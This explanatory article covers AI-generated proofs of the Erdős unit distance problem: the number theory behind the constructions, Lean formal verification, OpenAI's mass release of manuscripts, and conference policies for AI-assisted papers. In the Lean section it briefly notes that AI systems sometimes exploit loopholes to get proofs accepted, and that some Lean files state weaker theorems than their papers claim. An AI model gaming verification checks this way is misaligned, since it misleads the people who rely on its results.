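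Trusting such a proof doesn't require reading a million lines, but someone does have to read the statement of the theorem. Morrison's notes specify that distance in the challenge means ordinary Euclidean distance. Some of mathlib's versions of the plane instead use the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences, which would make the theorem trivial. If half the points lie on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half on a parallel segment one unit to the right, then every point on one segment is at distance 1 from every point on the other, which gives n²/4 pairs.

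Checking a statement can be quick. In July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-generated counterexample to a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He needed less than five minutes to check that its statement used only mathlib's definitions and said what it should, and that the proof compiled.

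None of these projects has reported a mistake in the model's proof. The errors Buzzard found were in Aleph Prover's translation. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues applied Theo to two OpenAI manuscripts and five computer science papers, and it found a gap in a published proof in one of the computer science papers. Because Theo can detect such gaps, the absence of a reported gap in OpenAI's proof is more informative.

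Aleph Prover and Theo both worked from OpenAI's paper, so they didn't check the four-page proof by the nine mathematicians. The lean-eval theorem also establishes only that some positive δ exists, so verification of numerical values such as Will Sawin's 0.014 still depends on people who have read the arguments and on separate calculations.

### Alpöge's one-page disproof

Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof of Erdős's sharper bound, n^(1 + C/log log n). The theorem is that for every C > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than this many unit distances. Disproving this bound does not require raising the exponent by a fixed amount. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes the proof and a Lean version of it.

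Alpöge replaces the class field tower with fields that are easy to write down. Adding the square roots of the first g primes congruent to 3 mod 4 (3, 7, 11, 19 and so on) to the Gaussian field Q(i) gives a CM field of degree 2^(g+1). The steps use the first t primes congruent to 1 mod 4, starting with 5, 13 and 17.

The model had to force its primes to split completely, but Alpöge doesn't need to. In a field built from square roots, each of the t primes splits either into the maximum number of prime ideals or into exactly half as many. In Q(i, √3), for instance, 13 has four prime factors because 3 is a square modulo 13, while 5 has two. Each prime already splits in Q(i), so complex conjugation always swaps its prime ideals in pairs. Every prime therefore supplies at least 2^(g−1) mirror-image pairs, whether or not it splits completely. Choosing one ideal from each pair gives at least

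2^(t·2^(g−1))

ideals, all of which give the same product when multiplied by their mirror images.

The proof then sorts these ideals by class, as the model's proof does. The class number is larger than in a tower, because every new square root makes another prime ramify. The logarithm of the class number is at most of order 2^g·g log g, compared with t·2^g for the logarithm of the number of choices. If t is much larger than g log g, most of the choices remain. A second use of the pigeonhole principle deals with the units and leaves a very large set of numbers z that all have the same value of z·c(z). After rescaling, these numbers are the steps of length 1.

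The result follows from comparing three quantities, up to constant factors:

- the logarithm of the number of partners per point is t·2^g;
- the logarithm of n is t log t·2^g;
- log log n is g, provided that g is at least of order log t.

Dividing the first by the second gives an exponent gain of about c/log t, for some constant c. Erdős's bound allows a gain of C/log log n, which is about C/g. For any given C, the construction exceeds this if g is a large enough multiple of log t. The original grid has no extra square roots, so log log n is about log t and the two gains stay in a fixed ratio.

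This method can't give a fixed gain in the exponent. The class number limits g to about t/log t, so t must grow with the degree, and the gain, c/log t, falls to 0. With g as large as possible, the construction gives the n^(1 + c/log log log n) bound that Terence Tao derives in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*. This construction would therefore not disprove the looser conjecture.

| Construction | Degree of the field | Number of primes used | Exponent gain |
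|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | Fixed | Grows | c/log log n |
| Square roots | Grows | Grows | Up to c/log log log n |
| OpenAI's model | Grows | Fixed | Fixed δ > 0 |

Tao calls the middle one the "Mythos construction", after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. He thinks it could easily have come first, as a natural modification of the grid, and that someone might then have reached OpenAI's version by replacing the square roots with towers.

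Anthropic employees said soon after OpenAI's announcement that their company's Mythos model could also disprove the conjecture. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of Anthropic's coding agent worked on the problem, then one copy summarised their ideas for a new group of copies to develop. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model.

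*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and arrived at an approach closer to OpenAI's. After 15 rounds, it had a 22-page draft that uses unramified towers and aims for an explicit fixed gain. Like Xiao Ma's test of GPT-5.5, both attempts came after OpenAI's announcement, so the people running them knew a disproof existed.

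The Lean version of Alpöge's proof dates from 11 June. Claude, Codex and Harmonic's prover Aristotle wrote it in one working day. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the only deep result about primes it needs is a form of the prime number theorem that had already been proved in Lean. Reservoir also hosts an independent check that requires a reader to examine only one short file, which states the theorem. Erdős's conjecture, as he worded it in 1946, therefore had a complete formal disproof 15 days before Alexeev announced a formal disproof with a fixed gain.

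### How Sawin reached 1.014

Sawin proved that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^1.014114 unit distances, up to a constant factor. He kept the general plan of the model's proof.

Sawin's largest improvement comes from using smaller primes. In the nine mathematicians' worked example, 101 is the smallest prime that passes the tests for splitting completely. The smallest such prime usually grows exponentially as more primes ramify. Sawin lets a prime p have prime ideals of norm p² in the totally real field instead of requiring it to split completely. This halves the number of prime ideals above p but makes the condition much easier to satisfy.

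In the Galois group, Sawin sets the square of the Frobenius element equal to 1 instead of the element itself. Squares in a group of 2-power order lie in the Frattini subgroup, so the new relation never removes a generator. This lets him use 2, 3, 5 and other small primes, which the earlier proofs had to exclude. Each prime ideal must still split when i is added, but many small primes satisfy that condition.

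He also reduces the cost of the fields:

- His tower consists of unramified extensions of a quadratic field, so the root discriminant is twice the square root of the product of the ramified odd primes. The bound used by the nine is twice the product itself. For their six primes, this change would reduce 510,510 to about 1,010.
- He replaces the class number with the *relative class number*, the class number of the CM field divided by that of its totally real subfield. A theorem of Stéphane Louboutin gives a good upper bound for it. With Sawin's choice of primes, the bound is about 52,000 for each unit of degree, while the cruder bound used by the nine would be about 2.6 × 10^16 for the same fields.

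Sawin lets the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43 ramify and uses 22 primes between 2 and 179 to make the steps. He chose the primes so that none of the 22 splits in the quadratic field, because a prime that splits would need two relations. The Golod–Shafarevich condition then requires 13 + 22 + 1 to be at most 12²/4. Both sides are 36, so he cannot add another prime.

The remaining choice is how many times to use each prime. Raising a prime's power gives more steps but requires a larger set of points, and each further factor adds less than the one before. Larger primes enlarge the set more, so the best powers fall from 50 for the prime 2 to 6 for 179.

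| | Example by Alon and colleagues | Sawin |
|---|---|---|
| Ramified odd primes | 6 | 13 |
| Primes used for the steps | 101 | 22 primes from 2 to 179 |
| Powers | About 7.6 × 10^17 | 6 to 50 |
| Log of partners per point, per unit of degree | 8.8 × 10^−19 | 7.76 |
| Log of n, per unit of degree | 1.41 × 10^19 | 550 |
| Exponent gain | 6.24 × 10^−38 | 0.0141 |

Each unit of degree in Sawin's construction multiplies the number of partners per point by about 2,350 and the number of points by about 10^239. The exponent gain, 0.014, is the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors. The sets still have far too many points to draw.

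Sawin's main theorem covers only infinitely many n, but he also considers how often suitable n occur. The degree can be any large enough power of 2, so for every large n there is a set of at most n points that have, on average, at least about n^0.007 others at unit distance. Placing separate copies of this set in the plane until they contain at least n/2 points gives about n^1.007 unit distances. Erdős's conjecture therefore fails for every large n, with at least half of Sawin's gain in the exponent.

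### Later records and the limit of the method

Sawin wrote that his choices were far from optimal, and others began to improve them within a day of the announcement. The table of bounds in *Erdős unit distance exponent* records much of this work, most of which appeared on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow.

| Contributor | Date in 2026 | Exponent | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlewko | 21 May | 1.03184 | 74 ramified primes and 1,082 primes for the steps, found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
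| spiderduckpig | 22 May | 1.03335 | A finer version of the Golod–Shafarevich condition |
| Naslund | About 25 May | 1.03583 | Better class-number and geometric estimates, with 39 ramified primes |

More ramified primes help because the number of relations the group can absorb grows with the square of the number of these primes. In *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates*, Emmerich (2026) first reproduced Sawin's figure by computer. He then kept Sawin's 13 ramified primes and optimized the other choices with an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions. The search reached an exponent of 1.0152 in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Allowing 67 ramified primes raised the exponent to 1.031. Most of the improvement possible within Sawin's own formula therefore came from changing the set of ramified primes, and the later records required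 changes to the proof.

The highest exponent publicly reported by early December 2026 is just over 1.036. Emmerich attributes it to updates on MathOverflow in June, while Tao's post of early July still gives 1.03583. The table marks the figures after Sawin's as unverified. Several come from people working with ChatGPT. A program can check the chosen primes but not the changes to the argument. 1.014 is the safer bound to cite because it has a full written proof.

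Sawin also worked out a limit for his version of the method. Even if every small prime split completely in the totally real field and the relative class number were 1, so that it caused no loss in the pigeonhole step, the exponent could not exceed 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243. In this ideal case, only the primes up to 17 would be worth using, with 2 raised to the fifth power, 3 to the third, 5 to the second and the others to the first.

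The true limit is probably well below 1.243, since there is no reason to expect fields with all these properties to exist. Sawin suggests looking for lower bounds on the relative class number when many small primes split, perhaps with the methods of Ellenberg and Venkatesh. But the 1.243 limit assumes the geometric and pigeonhole estimates in his paper. Naslund changed both, so it doesn't automatically apply to the newer versions.

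### The upper bound

László Székely's short proof of the n^(4/3) bound helps explain why the bound is so hard to improve. Székely draws a unit circle around each of the n points and treats the arcs between consecutive points on each circle as the edges of a network. The number of edges E is twice the number of unit distances. Two circles cross at most twice, so there are at most n(n − 1) crossings. But any network with n points and more than 4n edges has at least E³/(100n²) crossings. Together, these two bounds imply that E is at most of order n^(4/3).

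The proof uses so little about circles that it works equally well with copies of the parabola y = x², and for parabolas n^(4/3) is the correct order of growth. Tao's example is a grid about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high. With a million points, it is 100 wide and 10,000 high, and the steps (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), up to (50, 2500), all lie on the parabola. From at least 37% of the points, any of these steps stays inside the grid. A better upper bound for unit distances therefore has to use some property that circles have and parabolas don't.

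In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) tried to run Székely's argument backwards. If a set had about n^(4/3) unit distances, almost every arc would have about n^(2/3) crossings, and a fixed share of the points would each be one unit away from at least about n^(1/3) others. Senger hoped to show that two points would then have to be closer together than the minimum distance allowed. He worked on it mostly between 2015 and 2021 and got stuck, then published his notes a week after OpenAI's announcement because of the new interest in the problem.

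The exponent exceeds 1 by somewhere between 0.036 and 0.333, a range spanning a factor of about nine, if we take the lower bound as 1.036 and set aside OpenAI's September manuscript on the upper bound.

### Different distances and three dimensions

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin tried to use the same fields to get few *different* distances, but the attempt failed because each helpful prime gains too little. The prime 3 excludes about one whole number in four from being a sum of two squares, but a larger helpful prime p excludes only about one in p + 1, so all the primes up to k together gain only a factor of about log k.

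For k = 10,000, that factor is about 9. Forcing the primes to behave as required would take roughly 33 ramified primes, which would lose a factor of around e^33, or 10^14. For unit distances, the same loss would hardly matter, because the gain would be about 2^1086, or 10^327.

Guth and Katz's theorem shows that no choice of tower could reduce the number of different distances by a fixed factor for each unit of degree. The degree in these constructions is proportional to log n, so such a reduction would bring the number below n^(1 − δ) for some δ > 0, which would contradict their lower bound of order n/log n. At best, another construction might improve slightly on the grid, which has about n/√(log n) different distances.

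In three dimensions, too, the obstacle to more unit distances is that each prime gains too little. A three-dimensional grid already has slightly more than n^(4/3) unit distances, because a suitable whole number m has about √m representations as a sum of three squares. Making a small prime p helpful multiplies the number of representations by only about 1 + 1/p, whereas in the plane it can double the number. The combined gain over all primes up to k is again about log k, too small to make up for the ramified primes. No known theorem rules out a fixed gain in three dimensions, since the best upper bound is close to n^(3/2), but such a gain would have to come from something other than the small primes.

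## Can such checking keep up with AI proofs in large numbers?

Victor Wang explains in the paper by Alon and colleagues that the checking went smoothly in May because the complete argument fits in a few pages and uses number theory from the first year or so of graduate school. He thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if the final version had been "a bit longer".

OpenAI also had only one result to check, and it settled a famous problem, so busy experts were willing to put other work aside for it. Few AI-generated proofs will have these advantages, and by October OpenAI was publishing such proofs by the hundred.

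Computers can probably keep up with checking whether AI proofs are correct. But the nine also simplified the proof, traced its sources and judged its importance, and there aren't enough mathematicians to do that for every new result.

### The release of 6 October

OpenAI's release of 6 October consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company would have needed about 6,500 mathematicians to give each manuscript nine reviewers of its own. Litt writes that his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few mathematicians that arguably every problem in it gets too little attention. Producing the results was comparatively cheap. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, or $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372, excluding failed attempts.

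OpenAI didn't present the manuscripts as finished work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on advice from the group at the Institute for Advanced Study that Melanie Wood had joined, and set up protocols for revising and citing the papers. The advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). OpenAI also warned in the notes to the collection that results without a Lean version might contain errors and that some results had been checked more than others (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

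OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the company's explanation that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, about geometric objects called Weil classes, is dated 18 September, so whatever checking OpenAI did in the 18 days before the release did not catch the error.

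None of the three had Lean code. A wrong sign is easy for a reader to miss, but a Lean proof can't contain one, because the step that depends on it would fail. The episode also shows how one mistake in a large collection can invalidate several manuscripts, because they build on one another. That risk didn't arise in May, when OpenAI had a single proof to release.

About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, so roughly 400 had none. If checking each of those took one specialist a week, checking them all would take about eight years of full-time work. That estimate includes only one reader per paper and no time for simplifying the proofs.

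### What Lean can and cannot replace

Later that month OpenAI showed how fast a Lean check can be. A model found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and it was in Lean the next day, a week before OpenAI published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. For the unit distance proof, a Lean version without unproved assumptions came five weeks after the announcement. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented its attempts at ten research problems, still described correctness as "hard to establish without expert review".

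Mathematicians can now do the same for their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

Lean can therefore take over most of the line-by-line checking that Litt and Will Sawin did in May, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the paper. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

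That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy, such as a wrong definition of distance in the unit distance problem, is more dangerous because a proof of the wrong theorem will pass.

The unit distance theorem is a favourable case because it involves only points, distances and counting, which Lean's main library already defines. For many other theorems, somebody first has to write the definitions. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond that library. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.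 Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

He thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against any mistake that would make the theorem false, such as a definition that describes the wrong group and so leaves the right one off the list. It is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it makes the theorem easier to prove. Only someone who reads the definitions can rule that out.

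Some of the Lean code from 6 October doesn't state the main theorem of its paper. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of the 290 theorems that have code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the Lean versions were complete.

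The same gap appears in OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but the six manuscripts also say that there are infinitely many, so a reader told that "the proof is checked in Lean" needs to know which theorem was checked.

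Someone independent also has to run the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He said he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could make it accept a false proof. Such flaws matter more when the code comes from AI systems, which sometimes exploit loopholes to get a result accepted.

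Buzzard has no reason to think that the October code would fail any of these tests. But five weeks after the release, nobody had yet run them systematically, even though reading a formal statement takes far less time than refereeing a paper.

The following table compares the work on the unit distance proof with what a Lean version would have contributed.

| Task | Who did it in May | What Lean contributes |
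|---|---|---|
| Checking each step | Litt, Sawin and other number theorists | Does it completely, once the proof is in Lean |
| Confirming that the theorem answers Erdős's question | The nine, easily | Fixes the exact statement, which a person must read |
| Simplifying the proof | Mainly Sawin and Wang, by their account | Can recheck a changed proof quickly |
| Crediting earlier work | The nine, in their abstract and introduction | Nothing |
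| Judging importance | Alon, Bloom, Gowers and others | Nothing |

OpenAI's ten results of August show that putting proofs into Lean does little to ensure that earlier work is credited. The company's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then put the arguments into Lean. Experts nevertheless accused OpenAI of failing to credit earlier work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The company replied that it takes responsibility for correctness, which the critics weren't complaining about, and that it meets "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It also promised small updates.

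A Lean version does guard against the persuasive false proofs that Wood warned about, provided that somebody has checked the statement.

### Will people still digest the proofs?

The sum-product disproof already supported Thomas Bloom's view that AI proofs still need people to digest them. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed other subsequent research, including Pohoata's *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*. A mathematician has to understand an idea to reuse it in a new problem, and a four-page proof with one split prime is much easier to learn from than 1.2 million lines of Lean.

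Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, want people to take similar care over Lean code. They are responding to enthusiasts who would like AI to put all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. The seven mathematicians and computer scientists support the goal, don't oppose using AI for it, and think a coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians are able to explore. But they warn that doing it poorly would waste resources at best and would more likely do "lasting damage". Such damage could occur, for example, if thousands of theorems depended on AI-written definitions that nobody had read. If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean would still accept all the proofs, but many of the theorems would not mean what people thought.

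In a footnote to the companion paper, Tim Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, as well as at solving problems. His other forecasts from May have held up well, so this one deserves to be taken seriously. He doesn't discuss digestion there, but a system that could do all this could presumably also shorten a proof, explain it and find its sources. Mathematicians would then read such accounts more often than they wrote them, and human digestion would become rare.

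It could become rare for mathematicians to digest AI proofs, even if Gowers is wrong about this. AI systems can get cheaper and work through longer lists of problems, but training a number theorist still takes years. Litt suggests that AI's work may at least help people decide where to focus.

Bloom's argument concerns the value of digesting proofs, and it holds however rarely mathematicians do it. Over the next few years, mathematicians will most likely give a few famous results the treatment that the unit distance proof received, while most others get a Lean file, an AI-written exposition and perhaps one interested reader.

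OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. On 26 October it announced three results, including the local smoothing proof, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results, and it took their advice on how to release each one. In May the nine finished their simplified proof before the public heard about the result. With shepherds, much of that work can happen after publication, when more people can join in, but a theorem may then be public for some time before anybody outside the company can explain it.

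### Submission limits and videos

Conferences are also short of people to read submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. The organisers of the 2027 meeting say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. They worried about the number of papers, their quality, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. Submissions to SODA and ITCS, two other theory conferences, had already risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had tripled to 60,000.

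STOC now limits each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and name their authors, partly so that reviewers can use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. Authors may also use AI but must disclose any substantive use. Every listed author must be human, so OpenAI's unit distance paper, which lists only the company as its author, would not have been eligible.

The most unusual rule is that at least one author per paper must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties it overcomes. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

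This saves reading time, because a reviewer can judge a talk in half an hour, while a difficult proof may take weeks. It also returns some of the work of digesting the proof to the authors, who should be best placed to do it. But a video is weaker evidence of understanding than a live talk, since nobody can interrupt with a question, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. The rule could also lead the conference to reject a correct and important paper because its author explains it badly.

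The public list from STOC shows 1,665 submissions despite the limits. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, or perhaps many more without new rules. The programme committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, every member would have about 50 to read in the 13 weeks between the deadline and the decisions, though they can pass some to outside reviewers. Watching the videos alone would take at least 555 hours. The growth may have come from more people submitting one or two papers each, which a limit of five per author does little to prevent.

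CVPR, a computer vision conference, ties submissions to the supply of reviewers. For 2027, each author may submit up to 25 papers, but only one of those may lack an author with the publication record needed to review. Someone new to the field who produces ten papers with AI can therefore submit only one, unless experienced researchers co-author the others. This is harsh on talented newcomers, but unlike STOC's limit, it ensures that most additional papers have an author who could review.
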